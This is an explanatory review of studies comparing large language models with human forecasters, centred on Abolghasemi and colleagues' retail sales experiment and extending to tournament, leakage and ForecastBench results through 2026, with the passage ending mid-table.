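# Mahdi Abolghasemi's comparison of language models with human sales forecasters, and what other studies of AI forecasting found

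## The controlled experiment on retail sales

Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru (2023), in *Humans vs Large Language Models*, tested whether large language models (LLMs) forecast retail sales more accurately than people do. An LLM is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that answers written prompts. In August 2023 they gave 123 business graduate students and five LLMs the sales histories of 24 products and asked them to forecast the next period's sales. They expected the models to be more accurate, reasoning that software is free of the biases that distort human forecasts. ChatGPT-4 did about as well as the students, while ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did much worse, almost entirely because of their forecasts for products on promotion.

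Mahdi Abolghasemi, the first author, works on demand and energy forecasting. He is a senior lecturer in statistical data science and sits on the editorial board of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, according to Queensland University of Technology's *Dr Mahdi Abolghasemi*. The same journal published the study as Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru (2025), *Humans vs. large language models*. The authors had revised an earlier preprint in May 2024, and some of the numbers changed substantially between the preprint and the published paper.

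### Two kinds of judgmental forecast

Judgmental forecasting in business usually starts with a statistical forecast, which software computes from past data using a formula. A planner then reviews the forecast and may use their own judgment to change it. Typical reasons are promotions, competitors' activity and special events, according to *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), a paper about an LLM system that makes such changes itself. The planner's changes can help or hurt. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, note that people can be good at spotting breaks from past patterns that the formula can't detect, but that they also stick too closely to the numbers they are shown and see patterns where none exist.

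The other form of judgmental forecasting is estimating the probability of an event, such as an election result. Schoenegger and Park tested GPT-4 on this in a 2023 forecasting tournament.

The two tasks need different scores. For sales, the usual one is the absolute percentage error (APE), the distance between forecast and actual value as a percentage of the actual value:

APE = |forecast − actual| ÷ actual × 100

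If a planner forecasts 900 units and the shop sells 1,000, the APE is 10%. A lower APE is better. A forecast that is far too high can be wrong by several hundred percent, and a few such errors can sharply raise the mean over many forecasts, so it is often useful to check the median as well.

The Brier score, the common measure for probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are again better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. An APE can't be converted into a Brier score, so results on sales can't be compared directly with results on world events.

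### What the students and the models had to do

The experiment used real sales data from an Australian manufacturer of health and breakfast foods that sells mainly through two retailers. Each of the 24 series covered 24 past periods, and forecasters had to predict sales in period 25. They knew whether the product would be on promotion in that period, and whether competitors' activity would raise or lower sales, by at most 10%. They also had a statistical forecast to start from.

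That statistical forecast was either a baseline or an advanced one. The baseline used exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives recent periods more weight, and it ignored promotions. The advanced forecast used a dynamic linear regression that accounted for the promotion. Neither included the competitor effect, so anyone who wanted to include it had to use judgment.

The experiment had six conditions. Four were for products on promotion, which came with either type of forecast and either a positive or a negative competitor effect. The other two were for products without a promotion, which always came with the baseline forecast and either competitor effect. Of the 24 products, 17 were on promotion and seven were not.

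The students were 24 years old on average, had about a year and a half of business experience, and had all completed a course in time series forecasting. They worked in a laboratory, where they viewed a chart of past sales and past statistical forecasts on a screen and typed one number per product. They had no time limit. The researchers paid each of them between 5 and 20 Australian dollars, depending on accuracy.

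In the same week the researchers gave the task to ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-3.5 (from OpenAI), Bing (Microsoft), Bard (Google) and Llama 2 (Meta). All five got the same prompt, adapted from the students' instruction sheet by cutting the irrelevant parts and replacing the chart with a table. In it, the researchers told the model to act as the sales manager and explained how they would measure accuracy. They didn't include a worked example or tell the model to reason before answering, though both were already common ways to get better answers from an LLM.

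### The average result

Abolghasemi and colleagues compared the forecasters with a mixed-effects regression, which in outline looks like this:

APE = constant + (effect of sales volume) + (gap for this type of forecaster) + (deviation of this individual) + error

The volume term accounts for the tendency of percentage errors to shrink as sales grew. The individual term is needed because 24 forecasts from one student are not 24 independent pieces of evidence about students. The key quantity is how many percentage points of error a given LLM adds compared with the students.

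In the May 2024 revision, ChatGPT-3.5 was 14.77 points worse than the students and Llama 2 was 9.18 points worse. The gaps for Bard (4.89), Bing (2.73) and ChatGPT-4 (0.69) were not statistically significant.

The data are too thin to conclude from that last result that ChatGPT-4 and the students tied. ChatGPT-4 gave 24 answers. Single forecasts in this experiment scatter by roughly 11.5 points around their expected value, so the average of 24 has a standard error of about 11.5 ÷ √24, or 2.3 points. Differences between individuals add some uncertainty, which raises the standard error to 2.64. The 95% interval for the gap therefore runs from about −4.5 to +5.9 points. ChatGPT-4 could have been clearly better or clearly worse than the average student, and the difference would have been hard to detect in this experiment. The researchers would have needed roughly four times as many products to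 halve the interval.

The gaps also depend on which answers are included. The first version of the preprint used all 120 LLM answers and 2,952 student forecasts, while the revised models use 107 and 2,866.

| LLM | Answers, first version | Gap to students (points of APE) | Answers, May 2024 | Gap to students (points of APE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 24 | −1.22 | 24 | +0.69 |
| Bing | 24 | +4.07 | 23 | +2.73 |
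| Bard | 24 | +13.44 | 20 | +4.89 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | +20.28 | 19 | +9.18 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 24 | +19.28 | 21 | +14.77 |

The missing forecasts must have included some very large errors, because the unexplained variance in the students' results fell by almost half when only 3% of their forecasts were left out. All 13 of the missing LLM answers were for products on promotion. Leaving out extreme values is normal in statistics and keeps a few typing errors from dominating the results, but here it favored the weaker models. Bard's gap was significant in the first version but not in the second. Bard's four missing answers would still have affected a company that used them to order stock.

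ChatGPT-4 lost no answers at all. Its gap changed sign anyway, probably because the students' average improved once their worst forecasts were gone.

### Promotions made the difference

The overall averages don't show a split in the results. The medians in the table below come from the May 2024 revision, and the means come from the first version, with every answer included. All figures are percentages of actual sales.

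| Forecaster | Median APE, no promotion | Median APE, promotion | Mean APE, no promotion | Mean APE, promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 7.14 | 7.96 | 9.69 | 14.86 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 5.20 | 10.3 | 10.15 | 12.95 |
| Bing | 5.68 | 10.25 | 9.79 | 20.57 |
| Bard | 7.38 | 19.82 | 8.89 | 34.17 |
| Llama 2 | 4.99 | 23.28 | 7.53 | 44.37 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 4.54 | 35.76 | 6.49 | 43.39 |

For the seven products without a promotion, four of the five LLMs had a lower median error than the students. ChatGPT-3.5, the worst model overall, had the lowest, but seven products are too few for the ranking to mean much. For products with a promotion, the students had the lowest median error, and three of the models became much less accurate.

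Abolghasemi and colleagues break their results down in seven ways (overall, by type of statistical forecast, by promotion and by competitor effect), and the students had the lowest median error in only three of them. When the competitor effect was negative, for instance, ChatGPT-4 had a median error of 4.65% and the students 8.13%. The revised text nevertheless states that humans had the lowest error in all categories.

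On promoted products, the students had a lower median error than ChatGPT-4 but a higher mean error. This is probably because a typical student judged promotions better than ChatGPT-4 did, while a minority of students got them badly wrong.

### Why the models differed

The best evidence on what went wrong is a table of how far and in which direction each forecaster moved away from the statistical forecast.

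Bard returned the supplied forecast unchanged in 16 of its 20 remaining answers, so its score is largely the score of the statistical model. In those 16 answers, its median error was 17.5% with baseline forecasts and 4.5% with advanced ones, as one would expect from copying. If a promotion lifts sales from 1,000 units to 1,500, a forecaster who repeats a baseline of 1,000 is off by 33%, while one who repeats a forecast that already includes the uplift may be nearly right. The adjustment table therefore suggests that Bard improved with advanced forecasts mainly because it was copying better forecasts. In the first version of the preprint, the authors instead took the improvement as a sign that Bard could use the extra information effectively. Llama 2 did much the same as Bard, leaving the forecast unchanged in 11 of 19 answers.

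ChatGPT-3.5 always changed the forecast, and on promoted products it tended to lower it. Of its eight remaining answers that started from an advanced forecast, seven were cuts, and the median change was a reduction of 874 units. The median error of those seven answers was 32.6%. The model behaved as though there would be no promotion, although the prompt gave the promotion status and explained what it meant.

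ChatGPT-4 adjusted the forecasts much as the students did. It raised baseline forecasts by an average of 706 units, and the students raised them by 708. Both barely changed the average level of the advanced forecasts (−16 units for ChatGPT-4, −10.5 for the students). So ChatGPT-4 added an uplift when the formula had left one out, and on the whole did not add a second when the formula already included one. The averages could hide a lot of variation between products, but this seems to be the main difference between ChatGPT-4 and its predecessor.

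### The missing comparison

A company would want to know whether any student or LLM improved on the statistical forecasts. Abolghasemi and colleagues had the data to check this, but they do not score those forecasts on their own. Practitioners call such an improvement "forecast value added". Fildes and colleagues describe another article in the same special issue that uses this measure to examine planners' adjustments at a range of companies.

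The nearest substitute is the set of answers in which an LLM left the forecast unchanged. Bard's six unchanged advanced forecasts had a median error of 4.5%, and Llama 2's four had 2.9%. When students were given an advanced forecast, they rated it as their most important piece of information, at 5.82 on a scale of 7, but they changed it in 1,058 of 1,060 cases, and their median errors were around 8 or 9%. The students may have made a good forecast worse, but ten LLM answers are too few to show this, especially as they cover only some of the nine products that came with an advanced forecast.

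The paper's second main finding, that advanced statistical forecasts do not reliably help people or LLMs, needs similar caution. Advanced forecasts came only with promoted products, which were harder to forecast. The baseline group included all seven of the easy, unpromoted products, so a plain comparison of the two groups is biased against the advanced forecasts. Even so, in the revised analysis the students' error was only 0.8 points higher with advanced forecasts, and the difference was not significant.

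Among promoted products, the students did about 4.8 points worse with an advanced forecast when the competitor effect was positive, and about 5.6 points better when it was negative. There is no obvious reason why a competitor effect of at most 10% would reverse the value of a better forecast. The reversal may instead be due to which products were in each condition. Each model was tested on each product in only one condition, and the counts suggest the same was true of the students. With seventeen promoted products divided among four conditions, each condition had about four, so one or two unusual products could produce a difference that large.

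### How far the result reaches

The authors call their participants "human experts" in the abstract but, more accurately, "novice human forecasters" in their discussion of limits. They also tested one expert, whose mean error over the task was 6.12%, or 6.84% on promoted products. In the first version of the preprint, the students averaged 13.35% and ChatGPT-4 averaged 12.13%. One person is weak evidence about experts in general, but if this one is even roughly typical, ChatGPT-4 only matched a group with about twice the error of professionals, and the choice of students made the best LLM look much more competitive.

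The regression compares an LLM with the typical student forecasting alone. A combined forecast, such as the median of all 123 answers for each product, would probably have been harder to beat.

The models, however, had one prompt and one attempt per product, and all five systems date from 2023 or earlier. Abolghasemi and colleagues warn that newer models could change the outcome. That seems likely, since ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, which came from the same company, differed by 14 points on the same prompt. The data also come from a single food manufacturer, whose promotions may be easier or harder to interpret than those of a clothing chain or a hardware shop.

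The abstract of Abolghasemi and colleagues' journal article keeps both main conclusions, that the LLMs did not consistently outperform humans and that errors rose during promotions. It omits the first version's claim that errors also rose when the competitor effect was positive. For the students, that increase was about 2 points in the first version and disappeared in the revision.

Abolghasemi and his co-authors advise retailers not to rely on LLMs without checking how they perform in their own setting, especially during promotions, and to combine AI with human judgment in a way that suits the situation. They also want regulators to require human oversight when businesses forecast with AI. The data support the warning about promotions, at least for Bard, Llama 2 and ChatGPT-3.5. They don't support the advice to combine people and models, because no condition in the experiment had a student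 and an LLM work on the same forecast.

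## The first tests on world events, 2023 and 2024

By August 2023, when Abolghasemi and colleagues collected their sales forecasts, two other researchers had entered GPT-4 in a forecasting tournament on world events. Its forecasts were much less accurate than the combined forecast of the human participants. Over the next few months, other teams gave models news articles, trained them on good forecasts and pooled the answers of several models, and the gap between the models and the human crowd shrank. These models are all old now, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do, but the tests are still useful for working out why the early results differed so much.

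### GPT-4 in a public tournament

In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) used a public forecasting tournament on the website Metaculus that ran from July to October 2023 and attracted 843 participants. They used the 23 of its 51 questions that had yes-or-no answers. One asked whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the Moon, and another asked whether American car workers would call a strike before September 19.

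For each question, they started a chat with a fixed prompt, instructing GPT-4 to act as a superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts in tournaments), consider reasons for and against, and look at how often similar events had happened before. They then pasted in the background text and settlement rules from the question's Metaculus page. GPT-4 gave one probability, which they submitted and never revised.

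GPT-4 couldn't look anything up, so its only recent information came from the background text. The human participants could read the news and revise their forecasts later. Schoenegger and Park removed the second advantage by using the median human forecast from the end of the day GPT-4 answered. Typically, 37 people had made a forecast by then.

GPT-4's Brier score was 0.20 and the crowd's was 0.07. GPT-4 was not significantly better than a constant 50%, which scores 0.25. With only 23 questions, the 95% interval for its score runs from about 0.12 to 0.28, so it may have had some skill or none. The crowd's lead over GPT-4 is much harder to attribute to chance. The crowd was closer to the truth on 18 questions, and it was on the right side of 50% on 22, while GPT-4 was on the right side on 16.

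Schoenegger and Park considered whether GPT-4 was hedging by keeping its forecasts near 50%, but found no significant evidence of this. They had included the crowd's forecast in the prompt for some questions, and GPT-4's accuracy on those was not significantly different from its accuracy on the others. Its lack of access to news was an obvious possible explanation for its poor results, but they had no version of GPT-4 with news for comparison.

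### Adding news and training

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, made that comparison. They built a system around GPT-4 that finds current articles before it answers, a technique known as retrieval. It works as follows:

1. An LLM splits the question into sub-questions and writes search queries. For an election, these might cover campaign finances and the economy as well as the polls.
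2. The system sends the queries to two news services. GPT-3.5 rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and the system drops those with low ratings.
3. GPT-3.5 summarizes the remaining articles, and the 15 most relevant summaries go to the forecasting models.
4. GPT-4 restates the question, gives arguments for yes and for no, weighs them, and makes a first estimate. It then checks that estimate for over- or underconfidence and against historical frequencies.
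5. A second version of GPT-4, with extra training on forecasting, answers the same question without those instructions.
6. Each version answers three times, and the system takes a trimmed mean of the six answers, which reduces the influence of extreme ones.

The extra training in step 5 is called fine-tuning. Halawi and colleagues generated 73,632 answers to older questions and looked for those with a better Brier score than the crowd. Selecting by score alone would have taught the model overconfidence, because a forecast of 99% scores better than one of 80% whenever the event happens, even if 80% was more reasonable. They therefore discarded answers more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's forecast and averaged the rest with that forecast before training. This left 13,253 answers, of which they used the most recent 6,000. As a side effect, the training pulled the model toward the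 crowd's forecasts.

The test used 914 yes-or-no questions that opened after June 1, 2023, on five forecasting platforms. The researchers already knew the outcomes, so they simulated forecasting by picking up to five dates while each question was open and giving the system only articles published before each date. They then compared its answer with the crowd's forecast at that time. On the two platforms that are prediction markets, the crowd's forecast was the market price.

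| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Best unaided model (a late-2023 GPT-4) | 0.208 |
| System without news or fine-tuning | 0.206 |
| System with news, without fine-tuning | 0.186 |
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Crowd | 0.149 |
| System and crowd averaged | 0.146 |

The full system closed about half of the gap between the best unaided model and the crowd. Access to news accounted for 0.020 of the improvement and fine-tuning for 0.007, which supports the suspicion that GPT-4 did badly on Metaculus partly because its information was out of date.

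The last row of the table is a weighted average that gives the crowd's forecasts four times the weight of the system's. It beats the crowd alone by only 0.003, about the standard error of the crowd's score. But averaging the crowd with the version that had neither news nor fine-tuning gave 0.150, which was no improvement, so the full system may have contributed something the crowd had missed.

### The questions on which the system won

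Human forecasters can skip questions they know little about, so Halawi and colleagues also let their system skip some. On an earlier set of questions they had used for tuning, the system did best relative to the crowd under three conditions: the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system was forecasting on one of the question's first three dates, and its search had found at least five relevant articles. When all three held in the final test, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247.

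The win is narrow, since it covers 22% of the forecasts and both scores are so close to 0.25 that neither side did much better than answering 50% every time. Halawi and colleagues call the lead significant because it exceeds 1.5 standard errors, but the usual threshold is about two.

The system's lead over the crowd had also been far bigger on the tuning questions. When the crowd was unsure, the system scored 0.199 and the crowd 0.246 on those questions, compared with 0.238 and 0.240 on the test questions. An advantage often shrinks like this when researchers pick the favorable conditions on one set of data and then try them on another. The rule also depends on knowing the crowd's forecast, so the system can't use it without one.

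The system trailed the crowd most when the crowd was confident, because it rarely gave very low probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009 and one of 15% scores 0.0225. Neither is a bad score, but the difference adds up over hundreds of questions. Halawi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's safety training made it hedge.

### Leakage

Schoenegger and Park asked about events that had not happened yet. Tests on past events are much quicker, but information about the outcome can reach the model, a problem called leakage. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this can happen.

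The simplest is that a model may remember the answer from its training data. Paleka and colleagues say that a developer's stated cutoff for that data is only a guideline, and that the firm limit is the model's release date. Halawi and colleagues used questions that opened after the stated cutoffs, and they also quizzed their two main models about 20 major events from the summer of 2023. The models knew none of the answers. This is reassuring, but the newer GPT-4 came out in November 2023, partway through the test period, and 20 questions about major events can't rule out that the models had seen some information from after their cutoffs.

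Faint traces can matter a lot, as Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show with a simple model. Suppose that leaked information moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from the honest answer to the true outcome. The remaining error is (1 − *w*) times the original, and the Brier score squares it:

Brier score with leakage = (1 − *w*)² × honest Brier score

If a model would forecast 40% without leaked information and the event happens, it scores 0.36. A leaked hint that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, cuts the score to 0.09. That is three quarters of the improvement the model would get from knowing the answer.

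Search can also reveal later events. Paleka and colleagues found an article with a stated date of January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize from the following October. Even articles that are as old as they claim can hint at what happened later, because today's search engine selects which ones to show. When they searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute.

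The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Halawi and colleagues' data included a question on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A "no" could not be confirmed until 2036, so if the question had been resolved by January 2024, the answer had to be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset had this flaw. That share alone would have a limited effect on the system's average score. If 3.8% of the test questions had the flaw and the system scored a perfect 0 on all of them, removing them would raise its average from 0.179 to 0.186.

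Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that fixing these flaws would worsen the published results. A common check for leakage is to see whether a model does better on events from before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of it on five recent models, using only questions that none of them could have memorized, and four still failed. Models legitimately know more about the period just before their cutoff, so their forecasts get worse as events move further away from it. With better methods, such as looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in five models whose scores had looked suspicious. They didn't test Halawi and colleagues' system, so its score of 0.179 is plausible, but leakage may have improved it by an unknown amount.

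### Twelve models as a crowd

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, again used live questions. They suspected that GPT-4 had lost on Metaculus partly because one model was competing against many people. In a tournament from October 2023 to January 2024, they asked twelve LLMs 31 yes-or-no questions, three times each, and used the median answer. They compared this with the median human forecast in the same tournament, which had 925 participants.

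The LLM crowd scored 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19. The difference was not significant, and this time the LLMs beat the 50% strategy. The researchers also ran a test for equality, which they hadn't planned, and concluded that the two crowds were equally accurate to within 0.081. That margin is very wide, given that the LLM crowd's lead over always answering 50% was only 0.05.

The pooled forecast scored better than the twelve models did on average, which was about 0.23. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than either crowd, but the study was too small to establish that it was a better forecaster. The models' forecasts were also too high, averaging 57% when only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened.

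On the same website and with a similar prompt, GPT-4's Brier score went from 0.20 in the earlier tournament to 0.15, while the human crowd's went from 0.07 to 0.19. People can't have become that much worse at forecasting in three months, but the questions were different, and a few surprises among 23 or 31 of them can change the ranking. Paleka and colleagues point out that Brier scores depend heavily on how often the events happen. A forecaster who always answers with that frequency, *b*, can expect a score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for those that happen 5% of the time. Scores from different sets of questions therefore shouldn't go into one ranking.

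In a second experiment, the researchers showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and asked them to reconsider their own. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first forecast with the human median did slightly better, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

### Whether better prompts would have helped

The models in these studies might have done better with better prompts. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) explain in the journal version of their twelve-model study, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, that they chose their prompt mainly to get consistent output, not accuracy.

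Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested how much a prompt's wording affects forecast accuracy. They gave 100 questions to four models from 2024, first with a bare request for a probability and then with 37 variations. In their main analysis, none of the variations significantly improved accuracy. The best, which asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would happen, lowered the Brier score by 0.014. Two made the forecasts significantly worse, raising the score by about 0.03. One of these told the models to use Bayesian reasoning, starting from a prior probability and updating it on the evidence.

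They then tried 18 longer prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. One prompt was adapted from the superforecaster prompt in the twelve-model study, and another from Halawi and colleagues' reasoning instructions. Neither changed the score by more than 0.003. A prompt written by experienced human forecasters made the score worse by 0.023.

Better wording alone would therefore probably not have closed the gap of 0.13 between GPT-4 and the crowd in 2023. Halawi and colleagues also found that optimized prompts, without news or fine-tuning, improved on the best unaided model by only 0.002. It's less clear what this means for the sales experiment, because instructions to work through the information step by step might help more with ChatGPT-3.5's errors on promotions than with guessing whether a strike will happen.

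### Comparison with the sales experiment

| | Abolghasemi and colleagues | Schoenegger and Park | Halawi and colleagues | Schoenegger and colleagues (twelve models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Next period's sales of 24 products | Probability of 23 events | Probability of 914 events | Probability of 31 events |
| Error measure | APE | Brier score | Brier score | Brier score |
| Information given | Past sales, a statistical forecast, promotion status, competitor effect | Background text, sometimes the crowd forecast | Background text and news summaries | Background text; three models had internet access |
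| Human reference | Individual students | Crowd median | Crowd forecast or market price | Crowd median |
| Number of LLM answers | 24 per model, some later excluded | 23 | Up to five dates per question | 1,007 in total |
| Chance of memorized outcomes | Probably low, as companies rarely publish sales by product | None, live questions | Some, past events | None, live questions |

APEs and Brier scores can't be ranked together, and the ratios between scores can also mislead. If all of a forecaster's errors double, the APE doubles but the Brier score quadruples. GPT-4's Brier score on Metaculus was 0.20, almost three times the crowd's 0.07. The square roots of these scores show that GPT-4's forecasts were typically about 45 percentage points from the outcome and the crowd's about 26, a ratio of 1.7.

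The best achievable scores also differ. Someone who correctly forecasts a 50% chance of an event will still score 0.25. For sales, the limit depends on how erratic the product's sales are, so an error of 10% could be excellent for one product and poor for another. Across the studies, one can only compare how each model did against the people in the same test, and those groups of people weren't comparable either.

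Students forecasting alone are a much easier opponent than a crowd. For a simple average of forecasts, the advantage of the crowd follows from an exact formula:

Squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their forecasts

Suppose three people give an event a 50%, 70% and 90% chance, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. Their average forecast is 70%, which scores 0.09. A model that scores 0.117 therefore matches the average person in the group but does worse than the group's average forecast. The tournaments used medians, for which the formula isn't exact, but errors in opposite directions cancel there too. The same happens in sales forecasting. If one planner forecasts 900 units and another 1,100, and the shop sells 1,000, each planner has an APE of 10%, but their average forecast has an APE of zero.

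ChatGPT-4's tie with the students is consistent with GPT-4's loss on Metaculus. GPT-4 may have forecast as well as a typical tournament participant and still lost to the median forecast, but Schoenegger and Park don't report individual participants' scores.

The sales experiment compared LLMs with individual students. It was not a tournament and had no crowd forecast. Its weakest models did worse than the students, and ChatGPT-4 roughly matched them. Halawi and colleagues nevertheless describe both this experiment and Schoenegger and Park's study as tests on forecasting tournaments in which LLMs underperformed the human crowd, which is accurate only for Schoenegger and Park's study. The paper on the twelve models correctly describes the sales experiment as a test of time-series forecasting that found no evidence of LLMs outperforming people.

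## Live benchmarks and tournaments, 2024 to 2026

The 2023 and 2024 tests on world events were either small or used events that had already happened. Two organizations have since run larger tests on future events and repeated them as new models came out. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs the ForecastBench benchmark, and Metaculus runs contests between AI systems and professional forecasters. People clearly won the early rounds of both. By summer 2026, the difference between the best AI systems and the human experts was too small for either test to detect.

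### How ForecastBench works

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, tried to rule out leakage by asking only questions whose answers nobody yet knew. Every two weeks, software draws a new set of questions from a large bank, and it scores the forecasts as outcomes come in. There are two kinds of question:

- **Dataset questions** come from time series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of protests. The software fills in a template, for example whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Forecasters give probabilities for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.
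- **Market questions** come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus. Many are about one-off events. Forecasters usually see the platform's own price or crowd forecast.

The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and today's AI systems answer different ones, so the institute adjusts the Brier scores for difficulty. On market questions it uses the market as the yardstick, as Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, explains:

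Adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due

The superforecasters' median scored 0.0830 on the 57 market questions from their round that have resolved, and the market scored 0.1003. Their adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173, so they beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how other forecasters did on them.

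Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown the results on an easier-to-read scale, the Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines it as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Perfect foresight scores 100 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50.

### From a clear loss to likely parity

In the original study, the best LLMs, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did only about as well as the median forecast from members of the public. The superforecasters' median forecast was more accurate than the top model's (p < 0.001).

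The institute opened the benchmark to outside teams in October 2025 and let them use any tools they liked. A few months later, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, estimated the remaining gap at 0.017 Brier points. The best models had improved by 0.015 points in the previous year. Extending the trend gave an estimated date of November 2026 for models to match superforecasters, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

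AI systems may have matched superforecasters a little earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The top system, from the startup Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first from a named team to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In preliminary results, 17 entries ranked above them on dataset questions alone.

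Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that by about September the superforecasters had an index of 68.9 and the best AI system had 68.8. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and LLMs without special tuning scored just over 61. The 68.9 is the score of the median forecast from a group of 39 superforecasters. Harford describes it as the score of a typical superforecaster, which would be easier to match.

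### An old human baseline

The institute cautioned in its July post that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation from 2024, which becomes less reliable over time. It also noted that the confidence intervals overlap and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasized the first point more. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its description of the test is largely fair. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and made one set of forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news comes in. The AI teams have had two years since then to improve their systems. The company also objects that some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, need a sports database more than judgment.

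Dominus tested whether the human round happened to contain an unfair mix of easy and hard market questions, and found that correcting for the mix would change the superforecasters' adjusted score by only 0.0006. This supports the difficulty adjustment, at least for market questions. The test doesn't measure how the same people would do today, with more time and each other's help.

Published index values are also hard to compare across dates. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI entrant on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' figure had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. The index adds the average difficulty of all market questions back to each adjusted score, and newer questions had raised that average.

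A new round with superforecasters would settle much of this. The institute planned one for fall 2026 but had apparently published no results by early December. On November 19, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July post as the evidence for parity. Alexander wrote it after talking with people at the institute.

### Beating the market price

Matching superforecasters on market questions is less impressive if both sides start from the market's already good forecast. Dominus therefore compared 527 entries with the market price. Of these, 442 were significantly worse, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

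The correction matters because luck alone produces some winners when hundreds of entries compete. About 90 entries were close enough to the market that their true advantage could be zero. If it were zero for all of them, chance would still put about two significantly ahead. That matches the actual result, in which two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, were significantly ahead.

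Dominus argues that an uncorrected test is appropriate for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. Both pass it (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). The argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the reference group from the start. It's less convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute had singled it out for doing well on what must have been many of the same questions.

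The test is also harder than the summary of the analysis suggests. Dominus says that the entries failed to beat the price they were shown, but the test compares them with the price on the due date, which is ten days newer and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). On the published leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored better than they would have by copying the older price. The harder test is still sensible for systems that can search the web, because they can look up the newer price.

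Ordinary models forecast much better when they are given the market price. The institute runs its own standard LLMs both with and without it. Without the price, their median index on market questions was 51.5, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With it, they reached 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged. So on average, the models' changes made the supplied forecast worse, which may also have happened when students adjusted the advanced sales forecasts in Abolghasemi and colleagues' experiment.

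Good Judgment also points to a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions from November 2024 onward. The AI system was as accurate as the market, but its written explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its own superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by having people and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions at about the same time. In the spring 2026 contest, ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered in the final 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* compares the combined forecast of the ten professionals with that of the ten best bots. Metaculus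 picks those bots by their scores on a separate set of questions, so that lucky forecasts on the questions used for the comparison don't affect which bots are chosen.

For a yes-or-no question on an event that happens, the score is:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the professionals give it 66%, and it happens, the bots score −9.5. If it doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities of "no", 40% and 34%, and the bots score +16.3. A score of zero means equal accuracy. An average of −20 roughly means that the bots gave the actual outcomes 18% less probability than the professionals did.

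| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
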